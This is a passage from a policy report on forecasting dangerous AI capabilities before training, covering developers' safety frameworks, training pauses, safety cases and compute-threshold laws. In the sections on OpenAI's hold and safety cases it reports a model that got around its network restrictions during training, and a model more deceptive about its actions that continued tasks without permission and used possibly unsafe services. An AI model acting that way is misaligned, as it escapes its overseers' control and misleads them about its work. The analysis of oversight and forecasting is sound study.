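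### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

The Critical level is much more demanding. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level in hacking for Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. The announcement cites the company's 2023 framework and its biology warning as earlier preparation, but it doesn't cite any forecast that a model would become Critical in hacking, in 2026 or at any other time. The warning of December 2025 covered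 only the High level. OpenAI may have made an internal forecast, but none appears in the August announcement or in the fuller account it published on 1 September.

There were signs in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI previewed it, the company reported that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of exploits but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI judged that Sol was below Critical. An analyst could have seen from the tests which step was missing and asked whether the next model would be able to complete it. OpenAI added stronger safeguards to Sol because of the uncertainty, but did not publish a probability or date for a Critical successor.

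*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how such early signs can fail as a warning. Evaluators hope to see weaker "precursor" abilities early enough to prepare for the dangerous one. If the gap between them is smaller than evaluators expect, the dangerous ability may appear before the next scheduled test. If one underlying improvement produces both abilities together, evaluators get no warning. Astra is closer to the small-gap case, since Sol had some of the required skills and Astra, its successor, had the rest. OpenAI hasn't published enough about earlier tests of Astra to show when it first crossed the threshold.

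AISI's trend could not have predicted when a model would reach Critical, because no one had established what length of hacking task corresponds to that level. About seven months passed between GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's decision that Astra was Critical. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models could complete would have grown by a factor of about 2.7 over that period. Even with a perfect extrapolation, a planner could not have known whether that growth was enough to reach Critical.

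A late warning is more serious for Critical than for High because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment at both levels, but during development only for Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI began pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, so some of that work had been done under weaker controls. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools after reaching the finding, and held back some larger training runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

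Further tests supported the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

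OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Astra meeting the Critical threshold 25 days before it decided that Astra did meet it. Acting on the weaker finding gave OpenAI more time than waiting for proof would have.

### Forecasts of direction and forecasts of date

OpenAI's warnings about High correctly predicted the direction of progress but gave no date, which made them much easier to get right than dated forecasts. Models had been improving at biology and hacking for some time, and the warnings needed only that trend to continue for a while. If GPT-5.3-Codex had also stayed below High, the warning would not have been proved wrong, because OpenAI could have applied it to the next model.

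A forecast that gets only the direction of change right can be enough when a safeguard is easy to apply. OpenAI treated every new model as potentially High, so it did not have to predict which one would cross the threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex did not cross it, but preparing for that model probably also helped with its successor. This approach is more burdensome when safeguards have to operate throughout development. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation that it monitors, and that the stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays. A developer could avoid some of this burden by predicting which runs will cross the threshold, but the errors in the VCT forecasts and AISI's trend give little reason to trust such predictions.

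A forecast can get even the direction of an effect wrong when the outcome depends on people as well as models. In Active Site's trial, the success rate was slightly lower with language models than without them. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial has not shown that the models helped.

### Why early errors can mislead

Forecasting errors on tests of AI ability have mostly been underestimates of progress. Parry and colleagues also say that benchmark performance has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations, and Pimpale and colleagues suspected that their agent forecasts for early 2026 were too conservative. However, part of this pattern comes from when people check the forecasts.

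Suppose forecasters expect 11 abilities to arrive in 2030, but one arrives each year from 2025 to 2035. The forecasts are correct on average. However, at the end of 2026, a reviewer can see only two arrivals, one five years early and the other four. Both suggest that forecasters underestimate the pace of progress, because late arrivals won't show up as errors until after 2030.

FRI's 2025 study is open to this problem. It covered 13 scenarios for what language models might be able to do. The early result that attracted attention concerned the VCT, and models have probably reached one other ability. Forecasts for the remaining scenarios could still prove accurate or too optimistic about AI. The VCT forecast was badly wrong either way, but it doesn't show how large the average error is.

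AISI's trend is less open to this problem, because slow progress would have shown up in the next few models just as fast progress did. The trend is therefore better evidence of underestimation than the VCT case, though it is based on two models and one kind of task.

OpenAI chose which warnings to publish, which introduces another bias, as it did with the forecast of GPT-4's loss. Reporters and researchers then return to the warnings that preceded a launch. Two successes out of two would be impressive if OpenAI had published every forecast, but outsiders don't know how many it made.

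A warning that "upcoming models" will be dangerous can't be scored, because it gives no probability or deadline. A developer could solve this by recording a forecast with both before each run, such as a 70% chance that a model launched by a certain date will be High in hacking. Forecasters often score such predictions by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The 70% forecast would score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happened and 0.7² = 0.49 if it did not. After enough runs, the scores would show whether the developer could tell dangerous runs from harmless ones.

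The Active Site forecasters made some predictions of this kind after learning the first results. They predicted what the success rate with language models would be if someone repeated the trial with newer models. Their median was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. One additional success in a trial of the same size would change the result by about 1.3 percentage points, which is almost as much as the width of that range. The forecasters agreed this closely even though their median in the first round was five times too high.

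## What do developers forecast and decide before a run starts?

In 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to record predictions of its models' abilities before training them. It does not appear to have published any such predictions since, and developers' safety policies now rely mainly on tests of existing models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back large training runs for safety reasons. OpenAI acted after an incident and worrying test results, while Anthropic acted without either. Neither company appears to have based its decision on a published forecast of the planned model's abilities.

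### OpenAI's plan to register predictions

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it planned to refine its forecasting methods and register predictions for various capabilities before it began training large models, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Registering a prediction means recording it with a date, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the result. OpenAI had registered a prediction of GPT-4's score on short programming problems before that training run finished.

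OpenAI may have continued the practice internally, but it has published nothing that outsiders could check. Its public warnings about biology and hacking gave no probability or date, and the pretraining losses it published in November 2026 are for models it had already trained.

Companies have a reason not to publish a detailed forecast before launch, since it would tell competitors how large the next model will be and what the company expects to gain. A company could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short code computed from the text, and release the text after the launch. Anyone could then recompute the code and confirm that the forecast had not changed. The company would have to publish a hash for every large run, because otherwise it could reveal only the forecasts that came true.

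### Tests at fixed steps in compute

The early safety policies relied mainly on repeated tests to deal with uncertainty about future models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of these policies and found that developers typically planned to evaluate models during training and both before and after deployment. All three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

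Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a run. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's promise, in its first framework from the same year, to evaluate its frontier models at every twofold increase in effective compute during training. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

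These intervals allow very different amounts of progress between tests. The last column below uses the earlier illustrative curve, on which ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 71%.

| Policy | Growth in effective compute between tests | Tests while compute grows tenfold | Score at the next test, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 3 | 57% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 1 | 63% |
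| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 1 | 67% |

Anthropic added a buffer to allow for progress between tests. It aimed to design each test so that a model would trigger it with about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided triggering a test, the next test would come after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which would still have to grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous.

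The buffer depends on a forecast of how quickly the ability grows with effective compute. If a new training method produced the dangerous ability after a threefold increase in effective compute, the model would have it before the next test. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* warns that OpenAI's step-by-step approach could similarly fail when something discontinuous happens.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI committed not only to testing models but also to forecasting how risks would develop, so that it would have time to prepare safety and security measures. Some of its duties began as soon as it forecast that a model would reach a dangerous level, even if no test had confirmed it. This was close to the method of functional safety, but a duty to forecast is of little use unless the forecasts are accurate.

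### What the later policies ask for

Anthropic added informal forecasts to its policy in October 2024. When it tested a model thoroughly, it would also estimate how likely further training and elicitation were to improve the results before the next round of tests. This is easier than forecasting the capabilities of a planned model, because the model already exists and the forecast covers only a few months. But an informal forecast need not include an error estimate, which a developer needs to calculate a safety margin.

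Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, replaced much of the earlier version with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Transformer, the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A forecast that the next model will be dangerous doesn't automatically stop the run, because the decision also depends on competitors' progress.

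OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement adds that OpenAI can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs automated tests that can keep up. A testing schedule based on pretraining compute alone would miss many of those improvements. The announcement does not mention forecasting a planned model's abilities.

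In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework defines systemic risk to include severe harm from developing or storing a model as well as from deploying it. However, the tests it describes take place mainly before deployment, and it does not require OpenAI to forecast a model's abilities before training.

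OpenAI does set some requirements in advance under this framework. Before testing, it decides which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier of risk, and it treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability because better tools may bring out more later. It also promises "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figures. Its example of a margin is applying safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a planner can't work out from this how far below the threshold a forecast must be.

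OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which remained the foundation for how it handled the most serious risks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing the thresholds set then. The company planned to add safeguards earlier in development and strengthen them as it scaled up post-training. No new edition appears to have come out by mid-November. OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of its safety posts, showed none between 30 October and 9 November.

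Google DeepMind replaced its fixed interval with alert thresholds. In the 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company sets an alert at a score that suggests a model could reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. When a model triggers an alert, internal bodies review and approve a response plan. Like Anthropic's buffer, the alert works only if the company can estimate how much the model will improve between tests. If it underestimates that improvement, it will set the alert too high.

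### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* gives forecasts a much more definite role. It is an example policy for developers whose models are still behind the frontier, with blanks for each developer's choice of benchmarks and scores.

The developer first picks inexpensive tests and sets thresholds well below the performance of human experts and earlier frontier models. It then fits scaling laws to its own models' results to estimate how much training compute a model would need to exceed each threshold. Staff periodically report these estimates to the chief executive, and the developer discusses them with an outside auditor every three to six months. This gives the developer time to prepare before it needs the stricter measures.

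Once a model crosses any of these early thresholds, the developer must write a "pre-scaleup safety case" before training its leading models further. In it, the developer must use evidence from tests, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour to show that the next increase in scale won't take a model past a dangerous threshold for which safeguards are missing. An outside organisation must approve the safety case. The developer may train only as far as the approved case allows, and must repeat the tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

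An invented example shows how forecast error would limit the next run. Suppose that the latest model scores 40 on a test of a dangerous skill, the threshold is 60, and scores rise by 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If the forecast were perfect, the developer could use up to ten times as much compute before needing the safeguards. With an error, it must first subtract a safety margin from the 20 points that remain. If it accepts a 1% chance of missing the crossing, as in the earlier examples, the limits are these:

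| Forecast error (σ) | Safety margin | Largest permitted increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 10 times |
| 4.3 points | 10 points | 3.2 times |
| 6.4 points | 15 points | 1.8 times |
| 10 points | 23 points | None |

The third row uses the error of the best long-range benchmark forecasts. Even with that accuracy, a developer would need the safeguards in place before doubling its compute. In the last row, the margin is larger than the distance to the threshold, so the developer needs the safeguards before any further scaling.

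METR also sets different deadlines for different safeguards, based on how late a developer can add them. The developer must protect the parameters against theft before it develops a model that reaches the dangerous threshold, but can leave most protections for users until deployment.

METR warns that the later, stricter part of the template may not be adequate for companies developing the most advanced models. The template also leaves blank the scores that would indicate a dangerous ability, so the developer has to make the hardest choice.

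### OpenAI's hold on its largest reinforcement learning run

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its largest planned frontier RL run was on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments as background to its new measures: the July attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking. An incident and a test of an existing model therefore prompted the hold.

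Help Net Security quotes OpenAI's plan to "conduct smaller-scale training and evaluations" before going ahead, to assess the models' behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

Of the decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026, this one came closest to using a forecast, because OpenAI used small runs to judge whether a large one would be safe. But OpenAI was mainly trying to predict propensity (whether the model would misbehave), whereas most research on scaling laws concerns capability. Even for capability, researchers have found RL forecasts highly reliable only up to about twice the compute used to make them, and only in mathematics. A small run may also give a model too little practice to discover the misbehaviour that a large run would reward.

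Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, instead of delaying for a fixed period. That approach depends on someone setting the standards before pressure to resume builds. OpenAI named the kinds of evidence it wanted, but a stricter requirement would also have stated which results would keep the run on hold.

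### A written safety case before reinforcement learning

OpenAI soon had to stop again after a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited internet access. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

Eight days after that incident, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether an RL run should go ahead. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The string of incidents that summer probably prompted the guidelines, which OpenAI described as reflecting what it had learned so far.

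Several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. According to IT之家, they include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would also be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI suggests making this part of their performance reviews. Research managers usually gain from starting a run early, and this rule would also give them a reason to look for problems.

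All of those reviewers work for the developer, whereas METR's template requires an outside organisation to approve the argument. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz supports giving many people a veto, and would add the board and members of the technical staff so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power. He considers the guidelines far better than existing practice, but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficient safety case for a very advanced model.

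The guidelines also provide for "pre-mortems", in which people assume that a project has failed and work out what could have gone wrong. The team can do this simple form of hazard analysis before the run. It helps find causes that a list of standard tests would omit, but only those the participants can imagine. Mowshowitz has a related worry about how OpenAI treats remaining risks, because a list covers only the risks that somebody has thought of.

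OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An AI developer has to argue for the safety of a model that the run will change, possibly in ways that earlier tests did not reveal, whereas an aircraft manufacturer largely understands how its design behaves.

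The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only RL. The safety case therefore comes too late to support requirements for the pretraining data.

On the same day, news came out that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests of the finished model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside services that might be unsafe. A forecast that alignment would not get worse from one model to the next would have been wrong.

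The late discovery was tolerable because OpenAI had not released the model. OpenAI hopes to do new RL runs on the same base model, which would mean repeating only the later part of training.

### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company applied these lessons across development. It divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

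OpenAI links these changes to the Hugging Face incident. They are also a sensible response to uncertainty, since the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows less about the model's alignment. Employees and customers get access only after the company has tested the model itself.

Training takes place within the first stage, so a review before internal deployment can keep a dangerous model away from employees but can't stop the company from creating it. OpenAI says it also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and has introduced safety cases. The account includes no corresponding review for pretraining based on a forecast of the planned model's capabilities.

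On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common capability limits. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To apply this requirement before a run, a developer would have to predict whether the new model would exceed the limits.

### Anthropic's postponement of pretraining

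Of these decisions, only Anthropic's delayed pretraining itself. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's parameters better and to improve its alignment.

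Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that there was no credible concern that one had occurred. The article also reports that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. The company has not tied the decision to a test result or a numerical forecast.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI is surpassing human abilities in one field after another, and that developers must slow down enough to get through this period safely. He therefore predicts that the next models will need better protection, but does not say which threshold they will cross.

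A prediction this broad can be enough for the measures Anthropic has chosen. The company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Better security protects a model whatever dangerous abilities it develops. Anthropic is also improving its pretraining data to make the model better aligned, which it can't do for this model after pretraining ends.

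The company now assesses significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, including how safe they are and how easily it can monitor the resulting models. Functional safety has a similar practice of reopening the hazard analysis when a system changes. The assessment also gives the company a chance to notice when a new method has made its old scaling laws unreliable.

A delay also gives researchers time to find further improvements, so a model that starts training in January could be more capable than the one planned for November. Anthropic has reduced this effect by moving more than 100 technical employees, many from capabilities teams, to safety and security projects. But WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.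 Anthropic would therefore need to update any forecast it made for a November start.

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. In principle, the start of the run therefore depends on the safeguards. But if Anthropic has not already written down what would count as enough progress, and decides in January after seeing what its teams have achieved, it could make the same mistake as the engineers who measured their shutdown function first and then wrote a requirement that it would pass.

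After an earlier round of slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. A company that announces its own delay can also end it alone, and outsiders can't tell whether it has met a requirement they have never seen.

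## What do laws and legislative proposals require before training starts?

Laws on frontier AI mostly use training compute to decide which models they cover, because a developer can estimate it before a run begins. European Union law requires developers to notify regulators once they know a planned model will cross a compute threshold. Developers that sign a voluntary EU code also agree to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk. American state laws require published safety plans but no capability forecast, although an early draft of a California bill would have required something close to one. Some proposals would let a government stop a run.

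### Why compute is the trigger

A developer can calculate a run's compute from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens, as in the Chinchilla example. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is above 10²⁵, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (risk of large-scale harm across the EU), but below 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law.

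*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives more reasons for basing thresholds on compute. A company can't easily cut compute without making its model weaker, and cloud providers can confirm how much it used without seeing its code or data. Large runs are also hard to hide. An Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week, so 50,000 of them would need more than ten weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations. The cost of such runs keeps most small companies and universities out of scope.

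Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude measure of risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They would therefore use a compute threshold as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and examine their models more closely. Tests of the model would then determine most of the safeguards. They make an exception for a few precautions, such as strong security during a large run, which a developer could drop later if they proved unnecessary.

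Hooker (2024) calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", partly because she argues that relying on them overestimates our ability to predict which abilities emerge at different scales. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the thresholds' limited purpose as a first filter, and they expect the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually. Her objection is strongest against a law that sets safeguards by compute alone. But a first filter also fails if dangerous models fall below the threshold, which has become more likely since 2024.

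Developers now get more ability from computation during use. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord warns that a model trained below a computation threshold could become as powerful as one above it if its user uses enough computation on each task. He adds that this has limits, since a model at GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. A threshold that counted computation during use would be hard to apply, because the same model could be above it for one customer and below it for another. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing thresholds and found that none creates a duty based on computation during use.

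Reinforcement learning (RL) has also weakened Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only pretraining compute. They based it partly on the fact that fine-tuning usually added about 1%. That was reasonable in 2024, but RL now adds much more. The EU's recital on the subject also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data production.

A developer can also use distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, to reach similar abilities with much less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to stay under a threshold, and treats algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take about 10²⁵ two years later.

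Thresholds can also catch too many models. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, was already above the EU's threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that evaluators could be overwhelmed by large but harmless models while smaller, dangerous ones escape attention. It agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute is at best a first filter. Capability tests would select models better, but they require a finished model.

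### Notice and risk assessment in the EU

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk or "it becomes known that it will be met" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The duty to notify can therefore apply before training. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that this is because developers plan training runs carefully and allocate the compute in advance. The duty is still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

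PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification must include the estimated compute and the method of calculating it. This requires the developer to forecast compute, but not capability. A developer can calculate compute from its own plans to well within a factor of two, but it can't determine from those plans whether the model will be able to break into networks.

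The Act also lets a provider argue in its notification that its model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the provider does this before training, it has no model to test, so it would have to rely on smaller models and a capability forecast.

The Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, protect the models and their infrastructure, and assess and reduce the risks, including those that arise during development. The Commission's guidelines start a model's lifecycle at the large pretraining run, and the lifecycle obligations apply from that point (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). Later training by the same company belongs to the same lifecycle (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025), so a company can't avoid the duties by calling the fine-tuned version a new model.

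Starting at pretraining is early enough to require good security during the run, but by then the developer has usually made its decisions about the data. Under the Act, a company that has given notice may begin training without anyone's approval.

The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with its AI Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter comes closest to requiring a capability forecast. Companies that sign must define tiers of systemic risk and describe the safeguards each tier calls for. They must also estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys or joint forecasts. Companies must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

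Together, these duties resemble a safety requirement written in advance, because the company must state which safeguards it will apply at each capability tier and roughly when it expects to reach that tier. But the estimate covers the company's future models in general and need not state how likely a particular planned run is to cross a tier. Forecasts of dates have also been poor, as the virology test showed, and the Code sets no standard of accuracy for them.

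The Code partly makes up for this by requiring lighter tests at chosen points in the model's lifecycle, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. It also requires a safety margin to allow for later improvements and for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, but it doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act but can show compliance by other adequate means (European Commission's *General FAQ*). The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations, including by fines, since 2 August 2026, under the timetable in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A missing notification is easy to prove, but it would be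 much harder to show that a company's estimate of a date was unreasonable at the time.

### California's attempt to require a capability forecast

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to determine, before training, whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a "hazardous capability". These capabilities included making it much easier to build weapons that cause mass casualties, or to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. The developer would have had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes that others might make after training.

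A developer could make the determination more simply for a model behind the frontier. The planned model had to be one that would do worse on all relevant benchmarks than a model that had already qualified, and be no more capable in general. The developer needed to forecast only that the new model would be weaker than the old one, which is much easier than predicting what a stronger model will do. A model meant to be the best in the world could not qualify this way.

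Under the bill, a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model, but it first had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained. After training, it could test the model and be released from some duties if the results were good. A poor forecast would therefore usually have led to more precautions. Given the forecast errors researchers have measured, nearly every frontier run would have needed them.

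Critics objected that nobody could prove in advance that a general-purpose model would lack a dangerous ability. The draft required a developer claiming the exemption to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, and critics feared this would expose engineers to prosecution for an honest mistake. But the draft also protected developers that made a reasonable error in good faith and reported it promptly. Supporters of open-weight models also objected that a developer can't control what others do with parameters it has published.

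Legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and later removed it, along with the threat of perjury. They also limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The version that passed in August 2024 still required security, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol before training, but these duties depended on compute and cost and required no forecast of capability. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

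This change was sensible for safeguards that a developer should have in any large run, but it removed the attempt to make the developer consider what a particular model might do before choosing its data. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. Hooker makes a similar criticism of compute thresholds.

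### State laws since the veto

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or have begun to train one and intend to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, set capability thresholds and protect unreleased parameters. They must also publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally.

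The law therefore covers some models during training, but it requires neither a capability forecast nor an assessment before the run. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the same approach. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups both laws with Illinois SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic backed. The Illinois bill does not appear to require a forecast either.

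A developer could still include a pre-training hazard analysis in its framework, and the state could then hold it to its published method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into its reporting requirements. However, a company that must follow its own published rules has a reason to keep them vague. Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company may submit one document to comply with the law and use another to make decisions.

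### Proposals for approval before a run

Some researchers want governments to review the run itself. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes phasing this in, with companies first notifying the government of planned frontier runs. Regulators would later require a risk assessment, possibly a safety case, with security details, testing plans and evidence of the expected capabilities. Eventually, companies might need approval for a run, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The run would not go ahead if regulators could not be assured that the risk was low enough.

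Belfield suggests giving companies access to the newest AI chips only if they take part, which would let a government enforce the rules before training. He expects this to add little burden, since companies already plan such expensive runs in detail and would only need to share their risk assessments. But he justifies using compute thresholds on the grounds that people often learn what a model can do only after training it. The same problem would affect the evidence of expected capabilities that he wants companies to submit.

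*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a more detailed system, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A company planning a model above a large compute threshold would apply for a "Training Authorization". The application would describe the model, the timetable and how the company expects capabilities to progress during training, and the regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures. During the run, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the company would plan an experiment to check each one, then carry out the experiments after training.

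This schedule uses the forecast only to decide whether to train. The regulator sets the detailed requirements later, when it can see partial results. In aircraft certification, the regulator can draw most of those requirements from the design. *Certified Safe* recognises that this is harder for AI models and recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints to learn how predictable and manageable training progress is. It also concedes that regulators don't yet have a comprehensive list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready to deploy, or reliable experiments for checking them.

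A regulator that approved runs based on forecasts would have to choose how much error to accept. In the earlier example, a model with a forecast of 45 had about a 7% chance of exceeding the threshold of 60, so a regulator with a 1% limit would refuse the run or require the safeguards for a dangerous model. If it applied that limit to every frontier developer, it would soon require those safeguards from almost all of them, and the forecasts would change few decisions. Approval would then depend mainly on whether the safeguards were ready, which inspectors can check.

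Such a system also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and companies could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the rule would constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with its evaluations. Lawmakers who require approval for training runs would also have to decide whether a company must wait for a late review or may start the run before it is finished.

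### Amodei's legislative principles

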